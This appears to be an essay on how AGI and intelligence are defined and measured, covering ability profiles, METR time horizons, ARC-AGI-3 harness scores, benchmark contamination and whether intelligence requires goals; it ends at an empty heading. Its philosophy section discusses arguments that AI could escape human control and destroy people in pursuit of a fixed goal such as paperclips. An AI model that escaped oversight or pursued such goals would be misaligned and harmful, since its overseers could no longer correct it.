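Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls learning efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. For example, an old judge who learns new things slowly may still be the most intelligent person in the courtroom.

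### Profiles of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of correlations between people's test scores. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, adapt tests of them for machines, and make each ability worth 10 points out of 100.

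| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. One sample question introduces the model to a person and asks for her name the next day. The test leaves out physical skills and specialized professional know-how. It specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two examiners may give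 the same model different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets exceptional performance in one ability hide the complete absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0 instead of 57, because one of its ten scores is 0. No experiment can show which total is right. A total of 0 seems too harsh, since a person who can't form new memories after a brain injury may still reason and converse well. But no ordinary adult has GPT-5's profile of full marks in mathematics and none in memory, which suggests that abilities do not go together in machines as they do in people.

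Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026 that also has ten parts, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call cognitive faculties. The group includes Shane Legg, the co-author of universal intelligence. Endigest, an automated digest of technology companies' blogs, lists the faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. This list leaves out general knowledge and mathematics, which make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Their ten abilities do not include metacognition, which covers knowing what one can and cannot do, and they give only 2 points to understanding other people's mental states.

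The two frameworks also compare machines with different groups of people. According to Endigest, DeepMind's procedure is to test a system on many tasks, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where the system's results fall among theirs. A system could match the typical adult on this scale and still fall short of a well-educated one. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework along with a contest to build the tests for it, so the definition came before at least part of the testing procedure.

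### What the work is worth

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An examiner would have to decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether to include manual work. The standard also changes as machines improve. If AI does all bookkeeping for almost nothing, the price of bookkeeping falls, and it becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work.

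Outperforming workers is also different from replacing them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. Aguilera Briones thinks the economic definitions can't be applied without evidence that AI has taken over people's work.

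In December 2024, The Information reported that, under an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. This threshold is more exact than the charter's and closer to an operational definition, because an accountant can check a profit. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because the same model earns more if a competitor goes bankrupt and nothing if its owner gives it away. A mediocre chatbot might also reach the threshold by showing enough advertisements.

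In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A contract of this kind needs an outside examiner, but the companies did not specify a test for the panel to use in their announcement.

### How long a task a system can finish

METR, which ran the trial with software developers, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

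*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is *h*, since *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose *k* is 1 and the horizon is four hours. The model would then complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes how long the tasks take people. The model itself may finish in minutes.

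In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A strong model completes nearly every task, so the few longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses one half. With *k* again at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon would complete 94 per cent. On five 16-hour tasks, the first would succeed two or three times and the second about four times, so one or two lucky successes could multiply the measured horizon.

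A long horizon also doesn't mean a system is reliable. If the same curve held for very short tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take people less than ten minutes. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so the horizon may differ for nursing or diplomacy.

### One model with two scores

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its launch announcement that the model had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that OpenAI itself did not call Astra AGI.

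ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9 per cent with one harness and 62.7 per cent with another. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

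| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness with OpenAI's features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard one. It also corrects TNW's own comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so Astra's improvement was large but smaller than the comparison suggested.

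OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when Sol got its low score. Its researchers found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

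### The model or the model with its harness

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because no model gets help that the others lack. For comparing a model with people, OpenAI's harness seems closer to the conditions people played under. In the standard harness, Astra is like a player who forgets after each move everything they did not write down, a limit that ARC Prize did not impose on its human testers. In OpenAI's harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

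If the harness is part of the examinee, there must be a limit to how much it can contribute. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra did write the programs itself, though. If the harness's designers had included a maze solver, the score would partly measure their intelligence, as with Chollet's chess program.

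A reasonable rule would be to fix the harness before its designers have seen any of the tasks, and to use the same one for every task. OpenAI's features nearly meet it because they are general and the company also uses them in its products, but OpenAI recommended them for this test after studying failures on the public games. Under such a rule, a claim about AGI would apply to a named model in a named harness, and a different harness would require a new test.

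Scores near the maximum soon became common. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100 in November. Comparing these scores with Astra's requires knowing which harness produced each. The test can hardly rank these models any longer, but it does separate them from others. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. All three tests are based on Chollet's definition, but someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would think this model nearly equal to GPT-6.2.

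### Astra by other definitions

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would add little to a model's total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is central to the games, is worth 1 point on that scale, and induction is worth 4. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. Astra may well have improved on the other abilities too, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's current tasks could probably give only a lower bound for Astra, and neither harness shows how much profit it will earn.

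Broader collections of tests do not rank models in one consistent order either. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October and Astra 57. Opus led on three of the nine tests, Astra on two, and four other models on one each. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. Opus scored 58 at its highest effort setting but 35 at its lowest.

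Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on skill acquisition, psychological tests and levels of capability did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24 per cent, so the result for skill acquisition would need rechecking now. Even so, Aguilera Briones reasonably concludes that such definitions measure different quantities, so better measurement will not make them agree.

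### Training for the test

A test can also stop measuring what it once did. As in a human intelligence test, a score reflects both a general ability and something specific to the tasks. When a company's reputation depends on a score, its engineers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which is often to improve the task-specific part. The score then rises faster than the general ability. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

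SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and companies long used it to advertise their models' programming ability. A model gets the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). These roughly 82 problems make up about one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

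These two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function name that the description never mentions. A model that understands the problem but picks another name fails, while one that remembers the original fix from its training passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer could do this for the earlier ARC tests by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. With millions of such puzzles, many of the secret ones would closely resemble a puzzle used in training. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3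 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle given as numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt did not mention them. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. The foundation now advises designers to make their private tasks different in kind from the public ones.

Artificial Analysis made a related change in October 2026, when it rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of it. The best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download, now or after a planned release) grew from 3 points to 12. We would expect this if the makers of open-weights models had trained more heavily for the public tests. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several of the tasks, and the leading models may just be better at the new ones.

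## Must an intelligent system have goals?

Every test in current use gives the system an aim that someone else chose, such as finishing a game, fixing a bug or earning a profit. Whether intelligence itself requires goals is a separate question, and people who argue about it often defend different claims. Some hold that an intelligent system must have goals of its own, while others hold only that it must be able to pursue goals someone gives it. The weakest claim is that measuring intelligence requires some goal or standard, which the tester may supply.

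A satellite navigation device finds a route to wherever the driver wants to go, but it has no goals of its own. If the device is even slightly intelligent, then a system doesn't need its own goals to be intelligent. A weather model outputs the chance of rain and can't pursue a goal even when given one. If it is also intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require the ability to pursue goals either. But scoring its forecasts still requires a standard, in this case that they match the weather.

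### Arguments for goals

In a Q&A for general readers, McCarthy (2007) called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck. A chess player who cannot move her arms and tells someone else where to put the pieces is no less intelligent. McCarthy did not say whose goals he meant. When asked for a solid definition that doesn't refer to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

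Other definitions seem to place the goals in the system. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 of behaviour appropriate to "the ends of the system". In 1958 David Wechsler, an American psychologist who designed widely used intelligence tests, defined intelligence as a person's capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment". Yet in Wechsler's tests the examiner sets the tasks, such as arranging coloured blocks to match a picture. The examinee's purposes matter mainly because she has to be willing to try.

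One argument for goals is that without a standard of success, nothing separates a clever act from a random one. Suppose a chess player gives up her queen and gets nothing for it. This is a blunder if she wants to win, but it may be the best move if she wants her young daughter to win. Someone who chose moves by rolling dice could have made it too. The argument is sound, but it shows only that whoever judges the move needs a standard, not that the player must have chosen that standard herself.

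Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent system must itself have motivation, which sets goals and measures progress towards them. To act towards a goal, a system has to rank some situations above others. A pure predictor has no such ranking, since it has learned only which symbols tend to follow which. It might give a patient in a story a 70 per cent chance of recovering without ranking recovery above death.

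They then look at five established definitions: Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's, Wechsler's, and two from statements by groups of psychologists in the 1990s. They argue that a system with motivation, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to predict and to learn from experience would satisfy all five, while prediction alone would satisfy none.

Ma and Narayanan are probably right about prediction, at least for Wechsler's definition, which mentions purpose, and for Legg and Hutter's, which requires an agent that acts. But it doesn't follow that motivation is necessary. Four properties can be enough for intelligence even if one is superfluous, just as flour, water, yeast and salt are enough to make bread even though it can be made without salt. One of the psychologists' definitions lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and doesn't mention goals.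 Ma and Narayanan simply assert that planning and solving problems are goal-directed.

They also don't require the system to have its own goals. They regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait rather than a part of intelligence, and say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. In their thought experiment, a person tells a language model with internet access to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model has to find work it can sell, compare what each method earns, and expand the best ones, but the goal of earning money comes only from the person.

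### Adaptation instead of success

Some researchers have defined intelligence without mentioning goals. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By insufficient knowledge and resources, he means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value if they come late, and that people can tell it anything or ask anything of it. Under these conditions no answer is certain to be the best, so the system has to predict the future from its past experience and divide its time and memory among its tasks.

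Wang judges an adjustment by the experience behind it, not by its result. Suppose a farmer plants in late April because she has not seen a later frost in thirty years, but this year a frost in May kills her seedlings. By Wang's definition she adapted, although waiting would have been better. Her neighbour's plants survived because he planted in June, but he did not adapt, since he planted late only because he had forgotten to buy seed.

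For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an instinct or an ordinary computer program. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order has no intelligence by this definition, even though it never makes a mistake. He grants that fixed abilities are usually simpler and more efficient in stable environments.

Wang's definition still involves goals. Knowledge and resources are insufficient only for particular problems, so something has to set the problems. His reasoning program, NARS, receives tasks, keeps goals and desires in its memory, and gives some tasks priority over others. However, Wang doesn't measure intelligence by success, which makes testing harder. He considers a system more intelligent if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, but he warns that a fixed set of problems may not reveal these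 differences.

### Prediction and compression

Other accounts identify intelligence with prediction, or with compression, which means storing data in fewer bits. The two are closely related. If a program gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, an ideal code can store that word in

−log₂ *p*

bits. After "Paris is the capital of", a program that gives "France" a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits to store it, while one that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits. Over a whole encyclopedia, the better predictor produces the smaller file. Hutter, the co-author of universal intelligence, has sponsored a prize since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia.

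A predictor doesn't need a goal, but whoever tests it has to choose the data and decide that fewer bits are better. The choice of data matters because no program can compress television static much, so a test on static would make every system look equally bad.

Predicting also differs from choosing. A perfect forecast of rain doesn't settle whether to take an umbrella, because that also depends on how much you mind getting wet. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, predicts the results of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Someone who thinks that intelligence is prediction can say that the reward only determines what the intelligence is used for. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires goals can answer that comparing actions also takes intelligence, and that AIXI couldn't compare them without a reward.

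### Producing more of the same kind

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from analogy and calls a system intelligent about a concept if, given some examples of it, the system can produce more. Ng's cases include ChatGPT drawing pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The examples need not look alike. A system given a horse as an example of transport might produce a car.

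To measure this, judges, who may be people or programs, give each original picture and each generated one a score between 0 and 1. For each judge, the tester combines the scores for each set, for instance by averaging them, and takes the difference between the two sets. If *S* is the original set, *Ŝ* the generated set, and σ the combined score from judge *f*, the gap is

Δ = max over all judges *f* of | σ(*f*, *S*) − σ(*f*, *Ŝ*) |

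The system passes if Δ is no larger than a tolerance ε. Suppose one judge gives the originals an average of 0.90 and the generated pictures 0.85, while a second judge gives them 0.80 and 0.60. Δ is the largest difference, which here is 0.20. The system passes if ε is 0.2 and fails if ε is 0.1.

Ng treats the pursuit of goals as a special case, in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward" and the reward signal is the judge. But somebody has to pick the concept and the judges in every other case too. Ng says practical needs govern that choice, so the choice reintroduces a standard.

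The definition is also too broad. A photocopier that reproduces the original pictures has a gap of 0 with any judges, because the two sets are identical. Ng accepts that systems that rely heavily on memorization can qualify, but few people would call a photocopier intelligent about animation. A tester who wants to exclude it has to require new pictures and decide how new they must be.

### Counting outputs

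Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures what he calls intelligence density,

*I* = log *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length in bits of a full description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. A rock has a density of zero because nothing we do to it produces a range of independent outputs.

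Choi's main example is multiplication. A machine can store the answers in a table, or it can store a small table together with rules for carrying digits, as children learn to do. With his estimates of 7 bits for each stored answer and 800 bits for the rules and the small table, the densities are:

| Method | Description (bits) | Pairs of numbers it can multiply | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 table | 700 | 100 | 0.009 |
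| 100 × 100 table | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| Rules, two-digit numbers | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Rules, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger table, which doesn't follow from his other numbers. The table's density falls as the table grows, because each new answer takes up more space. The density of the rules rises without limit, because the same 800 bits work for numbers of any length. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without bound. Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply, has a density of almost zero, however sensible its replies are.

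Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that density measures the capacity that makes achieving them possible, so nobody has to specify any. An engine likewise has a certain power before anyone decides where to drive.

He also says that the formula "makes no reference to correctness". But without correctness, a program that just prints back the two numbers you type counts as more intelligent than one that multiplies them. Its description is much shorter than the rules for multiplication, and it gives a different output for every pair, so its density is higher at every length.

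Choi recognises a similar problem with a source of truly random numbers, which technically meets his criterion. In that case, he calls correctness "the operative criterion" for whether the capacity is directed at a domain. He also requires the rule that a system applies at each step to detect when "the goal has been reached", though this can mean as little as a counter reaching 4. To rank multiplication above repetition, a tester has to supply a standard for which outputs are correct, but the multiplication program itself needs no goal beyond a stopping condition.

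### A model that only predicts text

A language model that has only learned to predict text is hard to classify because it is unclear whether there is a goal, or whose goal it is. According to the simulator view, such a model has no stable aims, but it can continue a text as many different characters would, and those characters have aims. If the text so far records a game between two chess masters, the most likely continuation is a strong move, whereas a game between beginners is more likely to continue with a weak one. The model may be predicting equally well in both cases, even though the chess is good only in the first.

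A tester measuring the model's intelligence must therefore decide whether to score its predictions or the character's moves. A score based on the moves depends on the text that came before them. GPT-4.5's results in the Turing test varied in a similar way, though that model had been through further training. It passed for the human about twice as often with a persona as without one.

The simulator view complicates Ma and Narayanan's argument about prediction. A purely predictive model doesn't act, but a harness can give it the record of a game, prompt it for a master's next move, and play the move it predicts. The model and the harness together pursue a win, although the model still only predicts. So whether prediction alone meets Legg and Hutter's definition depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system.

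Their argument also applies less directly to today's chatbots, which developers train further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Ma and Narayanan cite this training as a way for a system to learn to tell good from bad. The simulator view also fits these chatbots less well, because the training makes one character more likely than the others.

### Search without a fixed objective

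The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley questioned whether a search needs an objective at all. In one experiment, a program evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious method, keeping and varying the controllers that bring the robot closest to the exit, often fails in a maze with dead ends, because the robot can get stuck at a wall near the exit when the only route out first leads away from the exit.

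Lehman and Stanley instead kept the controllers that did something new. The program scored each robot by the average distance from where it stopped to the nearest few places where others had stopped. If the three nearest were 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot scored 2. If it stopped where many others had, it scored close to 0. Stopping in a dead end therefore earned a low score once many robots had stopped there. In a difficult maze, this method found the exit far more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

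This shows that aiming at a result can be a poor way to get it. But the search still had a standard, because the program ranked robots by novelty, which Lehman and Stanley defined as stopping in a new place. If they had compared the robots' speeds instead, the program might have collected hundreds of robots that hit the same wall at different speeds. They also had to know where the exit was to say that the search had succeeded.

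The case counts against the idea that intelligent behaviour needs a fixed target. The program favoured a particular spot only until enough robots had stopped there. If a preference that changes like this counts as a goal, then open-ended search has one, but an observer's record of the favoured spot would be out of date within a day.

### Play

A small child at play stacks some cups, knocks them over, puts one on her head and fills another with sand. Nobody has set her a task, and she may drop each aim before she achieves it, so an observer has no fixed goal by which to judge how well she is doing. Yet it would be odd to say that she stops being intelligent when she starts to play.

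A child playing with cups probably learns how they behave, and evolution may have favoured play for that reason, but learning this isn't necessarily her goal, even a hidden one. If we count every benefit of an activity as its goal, the claim that intelligence requires goals becomes almost impossible to test. It is simpler to measure what she has learned by giving her a task afterwards, such as getting a toy out of a narrow jar by pouring in water. The tester supplies the goal for that task, but the child may have acquired the ability while she had no particular goal.

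Play supports the idea that people can invent goals. In hopscotch, a child tries to reach the last square without touching the lines, though she could easily walk round them. She has set herself an aim that matters to her only because of the game. Ma and Narayanan would call this ability human rather than intelligent. Others think that deciding what to aim at is central to intelligence.

### Judging which goals are worth having

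Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, never decided that playing Go mattered, according to City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*. He argues that human intelligence is more than success at objectives set by others. He proposes a "Mencian test", named after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, which would look for compassion and responsiveness to others. He also asks whether a machine that recognised suffering and responded perfectly would be showing moral intelligence or only simulating it convincingly.

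A girl whose parents send her to Go lessons hasn't decided that Go matters any more than AlphaGo has, and we would still call her games intelligent. However, she can later ask whether Go is worth her time and give it up, which AlphaGo can't do.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence is the kind humans have, and it includes reflecting on goals and revising them. For example, a person who grew up believing that the purpose of life was to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

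They use the distinction to criticise a common argument that AI could end humanity. One premise is that AI may surpass people in virtually every domain and escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore be devoted to making paperclips, and might destroy us to make more.

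Müller and Cannon accept each premise, but for different kinds of intelligence. In their view, Bostrom's thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, while a machine that surpassed us in every domain would need general intelligence. Such a machine would be better than we are at ethical reasoning, so they see no reason to assume it would keep a goal as foolish as making paperclips.

Bostrom's thesis also challenges the view that intelligence by itself leads to good goals, but the strength of that challenge depends on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom took it to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Under that definition, the thesis is hard to deny, since a route planner works as well for a burglar as for a nurse. But the thesis doesn't yet show that a system able to reflect on its goals would keep them.

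Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, tries to show this. He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and its only criterion at that moment is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the old one. In special cases, changing its goal would lead to more paperclips, so it would change. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

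The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did switch, its goal all along must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply protects his argument, but if we can always describe a change of goal as following a deeper goal, no behaviour could show that a machine had revised its final goal by reflecting on it.

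Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine built to win at Go should be able to work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts, but that intelligence includes rejecting false ones, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the thought that killing everyone is bad is false unless doing so reduces the number of wins. He acknowledges that the answer may be different if some things are bad regardless of anyone's goals. Even then, a machine might know that something is bad and still not have the goal of avoiding it.

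Häggström suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. We don't see our final goals clearly, so we try several until one seems to suit us. That would be another failure of introspection, but this explanation assumes that we have final goals to discover, which he admits is debatable.

A simpler explanation is that people have many goals, which often conflict, and they can judge one by its effects on the others. Someone can give up gambling to keep her family without needing a single final goal or an objective fact about what is good. A machine with only one goal can't reflect in this way, but a machine with several could. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reflect on their goals because two goals conflict. The result of such reflection would still depend on the machine's initial goals, so this explanation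 gives no assurance that a more intelligent machine would be kinder.

A tester could measure part of this ability. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system warns that deleting names would do so without treating anyone. The system has noticed that the instruction differs from what the hospital presumably wants, and the tester can ask the hospital whether it is right. Testing whether a system chooses goals worth having is much harder. Two testers who agree on every fact about paperclips and ecosystems may still disagree about which goal should score higher. They would first have to agree on an ethical standard, and the score would depend on that standard, just as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

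## Can a system's goals be read from its behaviour?

A tester who sets a task knows what the examinee is supposed to achieve. People who found a machine on another planet wouldn't know what it was for, but they would probably still recognise it as the work of an intelligent builder. In 2008 Yudkowsky used such a case to test his own view that intelligence means steering towards outcomes that rank high by some goal. He imagined finding a machine of gleaming metal, with dozens of meshing gears and large currents running through superconducting cables. If he could see that it was well designed while having no idea what it did, he would seem to have recognised intelligence without using any ranking of outcomes.

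He answers that he did use a ranking, but one for the parts. A builder who wants the same result for years can keep using the same method, so it makes sense to build the machine from something hard that keeps its shape. Generating force in one place and carrying it to where it is needed is also usually more efficient, whatever the force is for. Most random shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other, so meshing gears are a rare solution to a common problem. *Optimization* makes the same point about the cables, which carry electricity very well whatever the aliens use it for.

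This reasoning works only if the aliens' goals are fairly orderly. Durable metal is no help to a builder whose goals change at random every second. We normally assume some order, so if aliens made cheesecakes in many places over many years, we would conclude that they like cheesecake. An observer who expected no order would have no reason to single out the machine, because the aliens would be just as likely to want dust or a rainstorm.

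One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a bomb is meant to fly apart, so gears that stay together are a sign of good design only if they are meant to stay together. That is true, but Yudkowsky claims that lasting parts serve a great many orderly goals, not all of them. Others replied that evolution also makes gears and generators, without any intelligence. Young planthoppers, small jumping insects, have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in step, and electric eels generate hundreds of volts. A well-made part is therefore evidence of some optimizing process, but an observer needs more evidence to tell a designer from natural selection.

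A harder objection is that we may only be noticing what is unnatural on Earth. The sand grains on a beach are often nearly round and last a long time, and visitors from elsewhere might wonder what the beach is for. One reader gave the example of a salt crystal with twelve identical faces. It is much simpler than a pile of mud, but it is far better evidence of design, because salt naturally forms cubes. Someone who did not know this would see nothing remarkable. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

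*P*(object | designer) / *P*(object | nature)

and Yudkowsky's reasoning about useful parts helps only with the top of it. An observer can recognise a machine without knowing its purpose, but not without knowing a good deal about what nature produces by itself.

### Goals as useful descriptions

The aliens presumably had goals whether or not anyone could discover them. Dennett's account of goals starts from the observer instead. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and assuming that it will act sensibly on them. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue will find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. This shortcut doesn't work for billiard balls, because we can only predict where they will stop by following every collision.

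The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which refers to achieving goals but does not say which systems have them. In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), he considers a thermostat. A person who lives in the house understands it best as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its sensor and switch. Sutton concludes that whether a system has a goal depends on how it relates to an observer. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), he describes a goal-achieving system as one that is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

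If we combine this with McCarthy's definition, the thermostat may have a little intelligence for the resident and none for the technician. An operational definition can avoid this disagreement by stating what the observer knows and has to predict. Two people who know only the dial setting and have to predict tomorrow's room temperature should agree that the goal is the more useful description.

Philosophers disagree about what this usefulness tells us about the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we can't explain AI systems well without describing them as agents, this is at least good evidence that they are agents. A tester doesn't need to settle this, because a description that predicts behaviour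 is useful for measurement whether or not the system is really an agent.

The description has to save some work, however. Saying that a rock wants to stay where it is adds nothing to saying that it stays there. *Optimization* proposes comparing the lengths of two messages, one that describes only what the system did and one that first states its goal and how capable it is. Suppose a robot crosses a building 1,000 times to reach its charger, from different starting points and around different obstacles. If each trip takes 20 moves and each move takes 2 bits to record, the full record needs 40,000 bits. Stating that the robot takes a shortest route to the charger might need 500 bits, plus 5 bits per trip to specify which of several equally short routes it took, for a total of 5,500 bits.

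### Purpose from the outside

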